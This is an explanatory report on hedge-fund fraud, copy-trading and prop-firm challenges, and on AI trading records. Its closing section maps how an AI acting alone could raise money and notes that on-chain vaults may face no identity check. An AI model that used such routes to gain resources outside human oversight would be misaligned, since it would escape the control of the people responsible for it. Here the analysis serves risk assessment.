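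BG Wealth Sharing called itself the world's largest hedge fund and promised at least 60% a month from AI trading signals. At that rate, $1,000 would become about $281,000 in a year. The SEC alleges that BG Wealth and a related trading platform collected more than $130 million (Romero, 2026, *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M*). BG Wealth did file a Form ADV, as an adviser exempt from registration. It allegedly sent investors to the SEC's website to see the filing and also used forged certificates with the SEC's seal.

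An investor who checked the form's details would have found a disconnected phone number, a virtual mailbox and an auditor not listed in any public register of accountants. At least seven foreign securities regulators had issued public warnings about the scheme, and authorities in seven US states had ordered it to stop.

The Argent Capital Management case shows that investors get little protection from the fact that a manager really trades. The CFTC alleges that the firm's owner raised at least $14.8 million from more than 60 investors and lost over $8.6 million of it in his own trading accounts. According to Romero's *CFTC alleges North Carolina fund manager faked profits, lost $8.6 million* (2026), he reported a 7.03% gain for May 2025, when his brokerage account fell by more than $320,000. In a similar pending case, the SEC accuses Sudheesh Nambiar, a California day trader, of raising about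 $43 million from over 400 investors with false claims about his success (*Complaint*, 2026).

### What direct confirmation would have caught

An independent answer from whoever held the money would have exposed most of these frauds, if the allegations in the undecided cases are true.

| Case | What was false | Would the holder's answer have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Peregrine | The bank balance | Yes, and the threat of it did |
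| Backward Hat, Goliath | The investments and the returns | Yes |
| BG Wealth | The trades and balances | Yes, because nobody independent held anything |
| Argent | The returns | Yes |
| Prophecy | Who had the money, and the losses | Probably |
| Crawford | The earlier record | Only if the investor asked about the old account |
| Infinity Q | The values of real contracts | Only if the banks gave terms and values too |
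| Allianz | The risk of real options | No |

An investor should therefore ask for more than a balance. The bank on the other side of a private contract can supply the terms and its own valuation. Banks' valuations are not always right, and a manager may honestly disagree with one by 10% or 20%, but Infinity Q valued one swap at about 220 times the bank's figure.

When investors check a new fund, the old brokerage account matters as much as the new one. The Swiss broker could have told Crawford's investors when the brothers' account opened, and that date alone would have ruled out 695 of the 793 trades.

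### How the investors differed

The investors in these cases put in very different amounts. The last column compares the average investment with $12,500, the price Brown and colleagues gave for an outside review.

| Case | Money raised | Investors | Average | Cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | $11 billion | 114 | $96 million | 0.01% |
| Goliath | $425 million | 1,300 | $327,000 | 4% |
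| Backward Hat | $600 million | 2,000 | $300,000 | 4% |
| BG Wealth | $130 million | 223,000 addresses | $580 | 21 times the investment |

These averages are rough, since most of the totals are minimums and one person can use several blockchain addresses. Still, they help explain why institutions mostly encountered false values and hidden risks, while individuals lost money to funds that may have invested almost nothing. An institution with $96 million at stake will usually insist on a real auditor and custodian, so anyone who wants its money has to pass their checks. Someone with $580 at stake is unlikely to pay for a review. Someone investing $300,000 could afford one, but may rely on a friend's recommendation or on the payments that earlier investors received.

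Small investors could have avoided these particular schemes without an expensive review, by rejecting any promise of 6% a month or by looking up the auditor. Institutions had a harder task. Infinity Q's investors, for example, could have read every document the firm gave them without finding the edited code.

### Frauds that nobody has found

The known cases can't show how common fund fraud is. Many were discovered because markets crashed, losses mounted or withdrawals exceeded the fund's cash. A fraudulent fund that still attracts plenty of new money, or overvalues its assets by only a few percent, may leave no public trace.

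Suppose regulators have exposed 20 frauds among 10,000 funds. If that is half of all frauds, there are 40, or 0.4% of funds; if it is a tenth, there are 200, or 2%. We can't tell from the list of exposed frauds which figure is closer to the truth. The number of cases also depends on how many investigators the SEC employs, so fewer cases in a year may not mean fewer frauds.

The cases also don't show how many frauds the checks prevented. Two investors turned Crawford down after asking to speak to its auditor, and the public learned of this only because the SEC later sued over money that other people had invested.

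## Copy-trading platforms, where money follows displayed results

Someone investing a few hundred dollars can't pay for a review of a trader's record, but a trading platform can do part of that review for all its users. It carries out the trades itself, so it has a record of what each trader earned. In *copy trading*, the platform displays these results, users choose a trader to follow, and the platform automatically copies that trader's positions in their accounts.

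### How copying works

Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, describe the usual arrangement. The platform ranks traders by measures such as last month's return or the percentage of profitable trades. A follower picks one, the *lead trader*, and sets aside money to copy their trades. If the lead trader puts 5% of a $20,000 account into a share, a follower who set aside $1,000 buys $50 of it. Followers can stop at any time, and the platform then closes the copied positions at the market price.

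Lead traders usually earn money when others copy them. In 2018 the broker eToro paid its popular traders up to 2% a year of the money invested in copying them. ZuluTrade, a platform for currency traders, paid by volume, about $5 for every €100,000 that followers traded against the dollar.

Suppose a lead trader has $20,000 of their own and $1 million from followers. A 10% return earns them $2,000 on their own money, while a 2% fee on the followers' money brings in $20,000 whether the year is good or bad. They therefore have more to gain from attracting followers than from trading well. A trader paid by volume also has a reason to trade often, even though each trade costs the followers money.

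### Who holds the money and checks the trader

| Type of service | Who holds the money | Who calculates the record | Identity check on the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker such as eToro | The broker | The broker | Yes, as for any client |
| Crypto exchange | The exchange | The exchange | Usually, as for any customer |
| On-chain vault | A program on a blockchain | Anyone, from public transactions | Usually none |
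| Sold signals | The follower's own broker | Often only the seller | Often none |
| App that mirrors public filings | The follower's own broker | The app | Not needed, because the filing names the investor |

A broker or exchange that calculates the record also holds the money, so the follower has to trust it with both. A fake platform can display any results, as BG Wealth's investors allegedly found. The follower should look the platform up in a regulator's register before evaluating any trader on it.

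An *on-chain vault* pools followers' crypto in a program that typically lets the lead trader trade it but not withdraw it. Anyone can recalculate the vault's returns from the blockchain. But the lead trader may be known only by an address, and can abandon a failed vault and open another under a new address. The program may also contain errors, and it may not stop the lead trader from using the vault to buy overpriced assets from their own second account.

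Signal sellers offer the least protection. They charge a subscription for trade instructions, which customers follow by hand or through software linked to their own brokerage account. The seller can't take the money in that account, but no platform has to confirm the advertised record. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, gives examples in *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025). In Canada, several groups sold signals from currency-trading robots through multi-level marketing, in which customers earn money by recruiting others. Belgium's regulator found foreign sellers hard to pursue, because general signals often don't count as investment advice and the broker that carries out the trades is licensed.

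### Real records that still mislead

A lead trader on an honest platform can't invent trades, as Crawford's founders did, but can choose which account to show. Suppose someone opens 16 accounts with $500 in each. Every month, half of the accounts that have won so far bet that a currency will rise and the other half that it will fall, and the losing accounts split in the same way. Each bet gains or loses 20%. After four months, one account has won every time:

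1.2⁴ − 1 = 107%

The 16 accounts together still hold $8,000, less trading costs. Followers who are shown only the winning account see a real record of doubling money in four months. An identity check makes this harder if the platform allows only one account per person, though the trader could still use friends' accounts. On a platform with thousands of users, lucky traders rise to the top of the ranking without anybody planning it.

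Displayed results can also leave out losses on open positions. Suppose a trader starts with $10,000, closes 40 trades with a profit of $50 each, and keeps one losing position that is down $3,500. The closed trades show a 100% win rate and a 20% gain, but the account is worth only $8,500. A follower should therefore look at the value of the whole account, including open positions, and at the largest fall in that value.

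Even an accurate record shows the lead trader's results, not the followers'. IOSCO warns that a popular trader's followers can move the price against themselves. If the trader buys a thinly traded coin at $1.00 and the followers' orders push it to $1.05, the trader shows a 5% gain because the followers bought at higher prices.

### How a ranking rewards risk

Apesteguia and colleagues ran an experiment at Heidelberg University that shows how this happens. Students chose among four assets, each starting at a price of 100, and could sell at any point over 40 periods. One asset never changed in price. The *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019) gives the rules for the others, including these two:

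- The mildest risky asset rose by 5% or fell by 4% each period, with equal chances.
- The riskiest asset had a 4% chance each period of crashing to 50 and staying there. Otherwise it rose by 10% or fell by 3%, with equal chances.

Suppose 100 people hold each of these assets to the end. The mild asset finishes at 122 on average and the riskiest at 118, so the extra risk doesn't raise the average return. But about 20 of the 100 people with the riskiest asset escape a crash and typically finish at about 366, while the other 80 or so lose half their money. Someone with the mild asset has roughly a 1 in 47,000 chance of doing as well as those 20, so the top ten places will very likely all go to people who held the riskiest asset. A follower who copies the winner into the same asset has an 80% chance of losing half their money.

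In the experiment, 176 students chose an asset twice. Before the second choice, some saw a ranked list of 80 earlier students' choices and earnings, and some of those who saw it could also copy a student on the list.

| Before the second choice | Students | Chose the riskiest asset |
|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 80 | 32.5% |
| Ranking | 48 | 48% |
| Ranking and a copy button | 48 | 65% |

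The last figure counts students who copied someone whose first choice had been the riskiest asset. Of the 17 who copied, 12 picked the top earner. Judging by their earlier choices among simple lotteries, only one of the 48 students with a copy button should have wanted so much risk. The more cautious students seemed, if anything, more likely to copy, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the group with the button, 29% looked only at the top five places and so never saw the bad outcomes.

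The group that could copy also earned the most on average. This was mostly luck, because most copiers followed the top-ranked student, who switched without warning to the mild asset for the second round and did well with it. IOSCO lists unannounced changes of strategy among the risks of real copy trading, where they could just as easily reduce copiers' returns.

The experiment was small, and its subjects were students who earned an average of €11.66. Apesteguia and colleagues think the effect may be stronger on real platforms, where luck is less obvious and people join to copy others. However, some platforms show a risk score beside the return, and the experiment did not. IOSCO reports that research at Strasbourg University for the French regulator also found that copy trading encourages risk-taking.

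### What data from real platforms show

Followers' money is highly concentrated. In May 2018 Apesteguia and colleagues collected the public rankings of several platforms:

| Platform | Ranked traders | Traders with at least one follower | Share of copying that went to the top 5% of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| eToro | 193,701 | 2,417 | 92.8% |
| ZuluTrade | 36,416 | 460 | 61.1% |

On eToro, about 120 people attracted nearly all the copying, and almost 99% of ranked traders had no followers. A good record on such a platform raises money only if it ranks very near the top.

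Apesteguia and colleagues also summarize studies of eToro's trading data. Pan, Altshuler and Pentland (2012) found that traders with followers were often, but not always, the most successful. Liu and co-authors (2014) found that copied trades made money more often than ordinary ones, but winning copied trades earned less than other winning trades, and losing ones typically lost more. A high success rate can therefore hide an overall loss. If 80 trades make $10 each and 20 lose $50 each, the follower loses $200 despite winning 80% of the time.

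Pelster and Hofmann (2018) found that traders with followers were more likely to sell winning positions early and hold on to losing ones. An audience may make people reluctant to admit a loss. Selling winners and holding losers also raises the percentage of closed trades that are profitable, one of the measures platforms use to rank traders.

### Copying Situational Awareness

Some apps copy investors who have not agreed to take part. Autopilot, a US app, builds portfolios from the public disclosures of politicians and fund managers and trades them in customers' existing brokerage accounts. The College Investor lists $445.7 million in a portfolio based on the politician Nancy Pelosi's disclosures, $64.8 million in one based on the investor Michael Burry's, and $43.6 million in one that an AI model built. The Pelosi portfolio trades two weeks late on average.

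In March 2026 Autopilot added a portfolio that copies the disclosed holdings of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund. The portfolio had attracted about $32 million by late July, according to *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up* (Stanciuc, 2026). After the fund's losses became public, customers withdrew $3 million to $5 million. More than 5,000 people left about $28 million in, an average of at most $5,600 each.

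The copy fell about 30% in July, while the fund lost 67%. Autopilot's customers owned the shares without borrowing, and they also avoided the forced sale to Citadel at a 10% discount. If the fund had held the same shares with $1.80 of them for each dollar of capital, its loss would have been:

1.8 × 30% + 1.8 × 70% × 10% = 67%

This can only be a rough estimate of the fund's borrowing, because the fund also held options and unlisted Anthropic shares. But with $4 of the same shares for each dollar of its capital, a 30% fall in their price would have wiped the fund out.

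By August 6 the copy had risen 35% from its July low and was up 53.4% since March, so the low was about 14% above the starting value. Since the portfolio fell about 30% in July, it must have begun that month at least 62% above its starting value, and someone who joined at the start of July was still behind in August. Early followers had done well, as had early investors in the fund itself.

The followers were also copying old information. Managers have 45 days after each quarter to file Form 13F, so the filing for June, due in mid-August, would still list shares that the fund had sold on July 30. The sale would first show up in the filing for September, due in mid-November. In this case the delay helped followers, because the shares rallied after the sale. A follower can't count on that, and a copy that misses both the borrowing and the exit is a different investment from the fund whose returns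 attracted the follower.

Autopilot now also recruits its own lead traders, called Pilots, who can launch a "fund" in minutes. Autopilot advertises that users allocated $1 billion to Pilots in less than a year, whereas the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman took ten years to raise $56 million. The comparison overstates the Pilots' success, because the money stays in customers' own accounts and Pilots receive a share of subscription fees instead of a percentage of assets and profits. Autopilot has paid them $8.9 million in total, less than a $1 billion hedge fund charging the average management fee would collect in a year.

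### What regulators expect

Most copy trading in the European Union already needs a licence. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, treats automatic copying as portfolio management in its *Supervisory Briefing on supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading* (2023). Giving customers a few minutes to cancel each trade doesn't change this. If customers must approve every trade, the service may instead count as advice or as carrying out orders.

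A firm that manages portfolios must make sure the trades suit each customer. ESMA expects it to select lead traders, check their competence and limit what they trade, so that cautious customers don't end up with risky derivatives. If the firm shows past performance, the figures should cover five years, or complete 12-month periods for a newer service, and should not be the most prominent part of the message. A leaderboard of last month's best returns doesn't fit these expectations well. The briefing isn't binding, however, and ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) extends only its guidance on classifying services to crypto.

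IOSCO's recommendations for platforms are similar, and also not binding. It wants platforms to have procedures for choosing and removing lead traders, to review how followers fare, and to examine whether traders' pay creates conflicts of interest. Some platforms already stop users from copying anyone whose risk score is too high, but some regulators found weaknesses in how platforms oversaw such controls. Japan is stricter about pay, and a lead trader who is paid for advice may have to register there. Japan's regulator thinks this is probably why copy trading is rare in the country. The only firm that offers it there does not pay its lead traders.

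The United States regulates copy trading under its general law on investment advisers. A firm paid to trade automatically in clients' accounts usually has to register with the SEC or a state, while someone who publishes the same portfolio to everyone can often avoid registration. Autopilot combines the two roles. Its advisory subsidiary is registered with the SEC, but it discloses that the outside "Pilots" whose portfolios followers copy are not regulated, have no duty to put followers' interests first, and may trade the same shares before followers do.

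## Trading firms that fund people who pass a paid test

A trader with no followers to copy their trades can instead pay a *retail proprietary trading firm* for the chance to trade a larger account. The firm sells an *evaluation challenge*, a test with a profit target and limits on losses. Anyone who passes gets a "funded" account and a share of its profits.

A professional proprietary trading firm trades with its own capital and bears the losses. According to *What is Prop Trading?*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, firms that sell challenges often don't trade with real capital.

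### How a challenge works

FTMO, a large firm based in Prague, sells a two-stage challenge. LuxAlgo, a vendor that can earn commission on challenges, lists the rules for a simulated $100,000 account:

| Rule | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Profit target | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Total loss limit | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss limit in one day | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Minimum trading days | 4 | 4 |
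| Deadline | None | None |

The daily limit includes losses on open positions. A trader who breaks either limit fails and loses the entry fee. A $100,000 currency challenge usually costs $100 to $500, and most firms refund the fee with the first payout, according to FundedTrading's *Prop Trading Career Guide*.

A trader who passes receives an account of the same size and up to 90% of its profits, according to FTMO. If the account gains $5,000, the trader receives up to $4,500. If it loses $10,000, the trader loses the account but owes nothing.

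### The odds for a trader with no edge

Suppose a trader has no skill and trading costs nothing. Their average result is then zero, whatever they trade. If they stop after gaining *a* or losing *b*, and *p* is the chance of reaching the gain first, then:

p × a − (1 − p) × b = 0, so p = b ÷ (a + b)

With a 10% target and a 10% loss limit, the chance of passing the first stage is 10 ÷ 20, or 1/2. The second stage has a 5% target, so the chance is 10 ÷ 15, or 2/3. The chance of passing both is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3.

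Trading costs reduce these odds. Every trade starts with a small loss because the buying price is slightly higher than the selling price. The FMA gives an example in which this spread is 0.8 pips in the market but 2.5 pips at a trading firm. (A pip is usually 0.0001 of an exchange rate.) Suppose the trader risks 1% of the starting balance on each trade and closes it after gaining or losing 50 pips. With the wider spread, the price must move 52.5 pips in the trader's favor for a win, but only 47.5 pips the other way for a loss. The trader therefore has a 47.5% chance of winning each trade, and this small disadvantage adds up over dozens of trades.

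Some firms use a *trailing* loss limit, which rises with the account's highest value. If a $100,000 account reaches $108,000, a $10,000 trailing limit rises from $90,000 to $98,000. From each new high, a trader with no costs has a 10 in 11 chance of gaining another 1% before losing 10%. To pass the first stage, they must do this ten times in a row:

(10 ÷ 11)¹⁰ = 39%

A daily limit hurts traders who make large bets. Someone who bets 5% of the starting balance once a day fails on the first losing day, so they need two wins in a row to pass the first stage and a third win to pass the second. Their chance of passing both is 1 in 8.

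| Rules and costs | First stage | Second stage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, no costs | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Fixed limit, 0.8-pip spread | 42% | 61% | 26% |
| Fixed limit, 2.5-pip spread | 27% | 49% | 13% |
| Trailing limit, no costs | 39% | 62% | 24% |
| Trailing limit, 2.5-pip spread | 21% | 46% | 10% |
| Fixed and daily limits, one 5% bet a day, no costs | 25% | 50% | 13% |

A trader with no edge could reduce the effect of the spread by making a few large bets, but the daily limit makes this risky. In LuxAlgo's simulations, the daily limit caused about two thirds of failures.

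### Reported pass and payout rates

In the largest published sample, which covers 300,000 accounts at ten firms, about 14% passed a challenge and 7% received a payout (Chmiel, *Prop Firm Crypto Payouts Doubled to $115 Million in Q1 2026*, 2026). The chief executive of another firm, The Funded Trader, said that 5% to 10% of traders passed and a fifth of those were paid, or 1% to 2% of all traders (Prop Insider, *The Funded Trader Reveals Harsh Realities of Prop Firm Challenges*, 2025).

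The rates in the larger sample are close to what traders with no skill would achieve. With a fixed limit and a 2.5-pip spread, 13% of unskilled traders would pass. About half of those who passed would then gain 5% before losing 10%, so 6.5% of the original group would reach a payout. The close match is partly a coincidence because the ten firms had different rules, and some of their customers may well be skilled. In *Prop Firm Math*, delphicalpha estimates that a 10% pass rate corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 to 0.6, but traders with no skill could also reach that rate if spreads were wide enough.

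People can also keep trying. FTMO's *How many accounts can I have?* sets no limit on how many challenges a customer can take. Someone with a 13% chance of passing each challenge has about an even chance of passing at least one of five. Anyone shown a certificate from one of these firms should therefore ask how many challenges the trader bought.

The same data help explain how the firms make money. The average payout was about 4% of the account's size, or $4,000 on a $100,000 account. If 7% of buyers receive one such payout, the firm pays out an average of $280 per challenge. If it charges a $500 fee and refunds it to those it pays, it keeps about $185 per challenge before other costs. With a $250 fee, it loses about $48. The FMA notes that some firms advertise discounts of up to 90%, which would be hard to sustain unless the firms paid far fewer customers.

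### Whether a funded account is outside capital

FTMO states that all its funded accounts are simulated, so customers who pass its test still do not place real trades. According to an older copy of FTMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the firm separately trades its own money and may use customers' trading data to do so. TradeInformer reports that FTMO's terms describe a payout as a reward for that data.

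My Forex Funds, run by Murtuza Kazmi through companies called Traders Global Group, was less open about this. It told customers that they would trade its money and that it made money only when they did. In a preliminary ruling in a case against the firm, the judge found that of about 24,000 customers with "live" accounts in the year to October 2022, at most 100 ever had an order carried out with an outside party (Quraishi, 2023, *Opinion*). The firm took the other side of nearly all the remaining trades in its own simulator, so it lost money when those customers won.

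From November 2021, My Forex Funds collected more than $310 million in fees and paid at least $159 million to successful customers. Its lawyer told the judge, "It's all fees." The CFTC compared paying customers from fees to a Ponzi scheme, but a challenge firm has no growing balances to repay and owes nothing to customers who fail. Like a lottery, it can keep paying winners indefinitely if fees exceed payouts. The customers' complaint would be that the firm misled them about how its program worked.

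A firm can copy customers' trades in the real market, but this is risky when few of them have any skill. Chmiel reports that Funded Unicorn said it had copied every funded position and lost a high seven-figure sum. The firm became insolvent in July 2025. A firm that only simulates the trades risks having to pay many customers at once if they win on the same trade. In March 2026 Finance Magnates reported that firms were banning gold trading because rising prices had strained their payouts.

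A trader with a simulated account controls nobody's money and has only a claim on the firm for a share of simulated profits. Even if the firm copies the trades, it can close a $100,000 account after a $10,000 loss, so it is risking closer to $10,000 than $100,000 on the trader.

The results are also a poor substitute for an ordinary track record. A simulator can fill a large order without moving the price, and the returns would probably count as hypothetical under the SEC's marketing rule. An allocator could ask the firm to confirm the trader's payouts, but payouts would show only that the trader had done well under that firm's rules.

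### The CFTC's case against My Forex Funds

The CFTC sued Traders Global and Kazmi in August 2023. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that the firm deceived customers about who was on the other side of their trades and used software to delay orders or fill them at worse prices, especially for customers who kept winning. Before the defendants could respond, a judge froze their assets and put the companies under a receiver's control.

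In November 2023, Quraishi found enough initial evidence of fraud to bar the firm from selling its programs while the case continued. The firm's lawyers admitted that it had used some of these techniques on certain traders, but argued that those traders were exploiting the firm. They also argued that customers had invested nothing, and that Kazmi was looking for "rockstar" traders who could succeed in real markets. But the few customers whose orders reached outside parties had lost money overall.

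The case failed because of the CFTC's own conduct. To support the asset freeze, its investigator had described C$31.5 million as a transfer to an unidentified account of Kazmi's. The money had actually gone to Canada's tax authority. Former judge Jose Linares, whom the court appointed to examine the matter, set out what the CFTC knew and when. According to Linares (2025), in *Report and Recommendation of the Special Master*:

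- On August 17, 2023, Ontario's securities regulator told the CFTC by email that the payments were taxes.
- On August 28, the CFTC filed its case with the false description.
- In September, it repeated the claim in a brief opposing the release of assets, and the defendants pointed out the error.
- On November 6, its investigator wrongly testified that he had learned the truth after the case began.
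- On December 1, the CFTC disclosed the email in a footnote to a brief about the receiver's fees.

The CFTC said the mistake was unintentional and did not affect the substance of its case. Linares recommended sanctions anyway, and the CFTC did not object. On May 13, 2025, Kiel's *Order* (2025) dismissed the complaint with prejudice, so the CFTC cannot bring the same claims again. The court also ordered the CFTC to pay $3.1 million in legal costs, according to Reuters' *CFTC ordered to pay $3.1 million legal tab* (2025).

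The dismissal did not clear My Forex Funds of the allegations (Today's General Counsel, *Proprietary Trading Lawsuit Dismissal Left Regulatory Questions Unresolved*, 2025). No court made a final decision on whether the firm had committed fraud. Still, much of the evidence about its simulated accounts came from Kazmi's testimony and his lawyers' statements, which don't depend on the CFTC's mistake about the taxes.

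### Growth, failures and regulation

The industry has kept growing. Chmiel reports that ten large firms made $115.1 million in traceable crypto payouts in the first quarter of 2026, up from $55.3 million a year earlier. The average payout was $1,865. By November, payouts by futures-trading firms had passed $265 million in 30 days, according to Cyprus Mail's *Retail futures prop trading enters a transparency phase* (2026). The two totals cover different firms and payment methods, so they can't be compared to measure growth.

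FTMO's parent company had revenue of about $427 million in 2025, from 1.27 million paid orders and one month of owning OANDA, an established retail broker. It bought OANDA that December for about $422 million, according to *FTMO Paid $422 Million for OANDA* (Shome and Adoni, 2026). OANDA's licensed business helped FTMO return to the United States, which it had left in early 2024. Returning customers brought in nearly 80% of FTMO's revenue. Many were probably trying again after failing, although successful traders also buy further challenges.

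Smaller firms have had a harder time. Between 80 and 100 closed from January 2024 to early 2026, according to Chmiel. One major cause was that MetaQuotes cut off many firms' access to its software in 2024 (Adoni, 2026, *Prop Trading Slips Down Paris' Agenda as the US Steps Up*). Other firms changed their rules when the business came under strain. In December 2025, FundingTicks raised its profit targets and cut traders' share of profits. Traders said it applied the changes retroactively and cancelled profits they had already earned. The firm then announced its closure, according to BrokersView's *Prop Trading Firm FundingTicks to Shut Down Following Rule Changes*. Funded traders therefore risk not being paid even when their trades make money.

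No country had passed a law specifically for these firms by April 2026. According to an official quoted by Adoni, the EU's securities regulator was not seriously discussing one in June, partly because the industry is small. In the United States, large firms such as Topstep have registered with the CFTC as introducing brokers, which pass customers' orders to other firms. In Austria, the FMA warns that even a firm with only simulated accounts may need a licence, and it compares paid challenges to gambling against a house that sets its own rules.

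### The most one trader can control

According to Myfxbook, FTMO allows algorithmic trading but restricts copying trades between unrelated accounts and high-frequency strategies that exploit its systems. FTMO also bans strategies that exploit pricing errors or slow data. Such strategies could earn large simulated profits that nobody could repeat in a real market.

FTMO's rules also forbid manipulative combinations of trades across accounts, including accounts at other firms. Otherwise a trader could buy two challenges, betting in one that a currency will rise and in the other that it will fall. Ignoring costs and the daily limit, one account would certainly pass the first stage.

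FTMO limits funded accounts to $400,000 of simulated money per trader or strategy, before any increases for consistent profits. It forbids people from registering more than once and may suspend accounts that make identical trades and together exceed the limit. Blueberry Funded applies the same limit to a whole household (*What is your maximum simulated capital allocation*). TRFC, which also has a $400,000 limit, allows one account per identity and bars duplicates that share an email address, IP address or payment method. Someone could probably get around some of these checks, but would risk losing the accounts and any unpaid profits.

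A trader with $400,000 at FTMO would receive at most $36,000 from a 10% gain. A trader who reached the same account maximum at ten firms would have $4 million in simulated accounts, with total losses capped at about $400,000 if every firm used a 10% loss limit. By contrast, the investors in AIMA's survey wanted a new hedge fund to have, on average, at least $94 million in real money.

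## Whether an AI could raise money on a trading record

To raise money on its trading record, an AI would need returns that investors believe and a way to receive their money. Few of AI systems' public trading records so far would persuade an allocator to invest, but most come from short tests, often of models since surpassed by newer ones.

### Records that AI systems have made

In Alpha Arena, the best-known public test of AI trading, the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in October 2025 and let them trade crypto derivatives for 17 days without human help. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while the other four lost heavily. Published figures for those four disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31% according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), but its final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading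 Tournament* implies a loss of 42%. The trades took place on a public blockchain, so anyone can recalculate the losses.

In a second contest, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares, under four sets of rules. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and that all 32 together lost about a third of their $320,000.

Other tests ran for longer. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes ten models that traded currencies, precious metals and a share index on live data. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested Steward, a team of nine AI agents, in a *paper account*, which uses live prices but no real money. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used a paper account. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues,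 2026) studied DX Terminal Pro, where people gave AI agents real money to trade highly speculative crypto tokens.

| Test | Starting money | Length | AI's result | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | $10,000 each | 17 days | Two of six made money | Not compared |
| Alpha Arena, second contest | $10,000 per account | 2 weeks | Lost about a third overall | Not compared |
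| HKU | $100,000 each | 6 weeks | +9.9% to −15.1% | Not compared |
| Steward | $100,000 (paper) | 5 months | +5.0% | +12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | Paper account | 5½ months | +34.5% | +14.4% |
| DX Terminal Pro | 4,984 ether in total | 21 days | Median account lost 51% | Not compared |

Steward trailed the index partly because it kept only 56% of its money invested on average. The account that Jia and colleagues ran did much better, but it also fell further from its peak than the index fund. It could also fall back on fixed rules, so its results may not be due entirely to the language models.

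The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made a profit in each, but the median model made money in only two.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much luck affects returns by running the same models several times on past prices. Two runs of the same model, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If returns follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs would typically beat the average by about 8.6 points. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 7.8% between January and November 2026, so someone who ran it 20 times could probably show one run with a gain of about 16%, ahead of the S&P 500 fund's 12.1%. An allocator should therefore ask how many copies of an AI its developer ran.

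None of the 91 runs Wang studied did significantly better than its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain. This doesn't rule out some skill, because a typical run could reveal only an advantage of about 14% a year or more, and the models were small or mid-size rather than the most capable available.

### Why tests on past prices flatter language models

A test on past prices is meant to show what a strategy would have earned, but a language model may already have read how that period turned out. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing prices from its training period to within 1%. Its errors were far larger for later dates.

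Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, but for dates after its training ended it fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

Careless timing of news can also inflate a test's results. If a company announces good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes, a test that matches news to prices by date alone may let the model buy at the 4:00 p.m. price. Wang tried a simple rule that bought shares after good news and sold them short after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade with this mistake, but lost 0.07% without it.

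These problems make results such as JPMorgan's hard to interpret. Eight of its AI agents beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds in historical simulations, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). An allocator would need to know how much of the simulated period the agents' training data covered.

Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding companies' identities. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a Tsinghua University test that did this with Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% while the index gained 36.9%, but another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%. Another way is to use only recent prices, as the StockBench benchmark did for March to July 2025. Most agents in that test failed to beat buying and holding, according to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial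 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). An allocator's simplest precaution is to ask when the model's training ended and ignore any earlier results.

### What people still do at AI funds

Numerai uses AI to develop trading signals, improve its risk models and help build its portfolio. Hedgeweek reports that Numerai also lets outside AI agents do research and submit predictions by themselves, and has recorded more than 100,000 sessions. But the company recently hired James Kavetas, who had led business development at another investment firm, to oversee investor relations and fundraising.

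Poesis, a California firm with ten employees, plans to accept outside money in early 2027. Its AI agents research shares and propose trades, but co-founder Alex Popa and his team approve every one, according to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026). The strategy has traded the founders' own money only since August 2026. Investors can also consider Popa's 15 years at Capital Group, a large fund manager.

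The hedge fund Situational Awareness spends about $18 million a year on Claude to help pick shares, according to *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026). Its investors still gave their money to a person, Aschenbrenner. Funds like this show that investors will accept heavy use of AI in a fund run by people, but not that they would accept an AI in charge.

### What an AI acting alone could reach

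An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own a fund, sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name. A company can do these things, but banks and brokers normally ask which people own and control it. Filers also give names on Form ADV and Form D, but those names can be false. BG Wealth filed a Form ADV, and the SEC believes that its founder used an assumed identity, Romero reports.

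The table gives rough estimates for an AI with a genuine and attractive record. The sums and times assume it has somehow met the requirements in the second column.

| Route | What it would need | Who would ask | Money within reach | Time to first money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional fund | Company, named managers, bank and broker accounts | Allocators, banks, the SEC | $100 million or more | About two years |
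| Small private fund | Much the same | Banks, brokers, some investors | $1 million to $50 million | Six months to a year |
| Copy trading at a broker | An identified customer | The broker | Usually nothing, occasionally millions | Months |
| On-chain vault | A blockchain address | Possibly nobody | Usually little, occasionally millions | Weeks |
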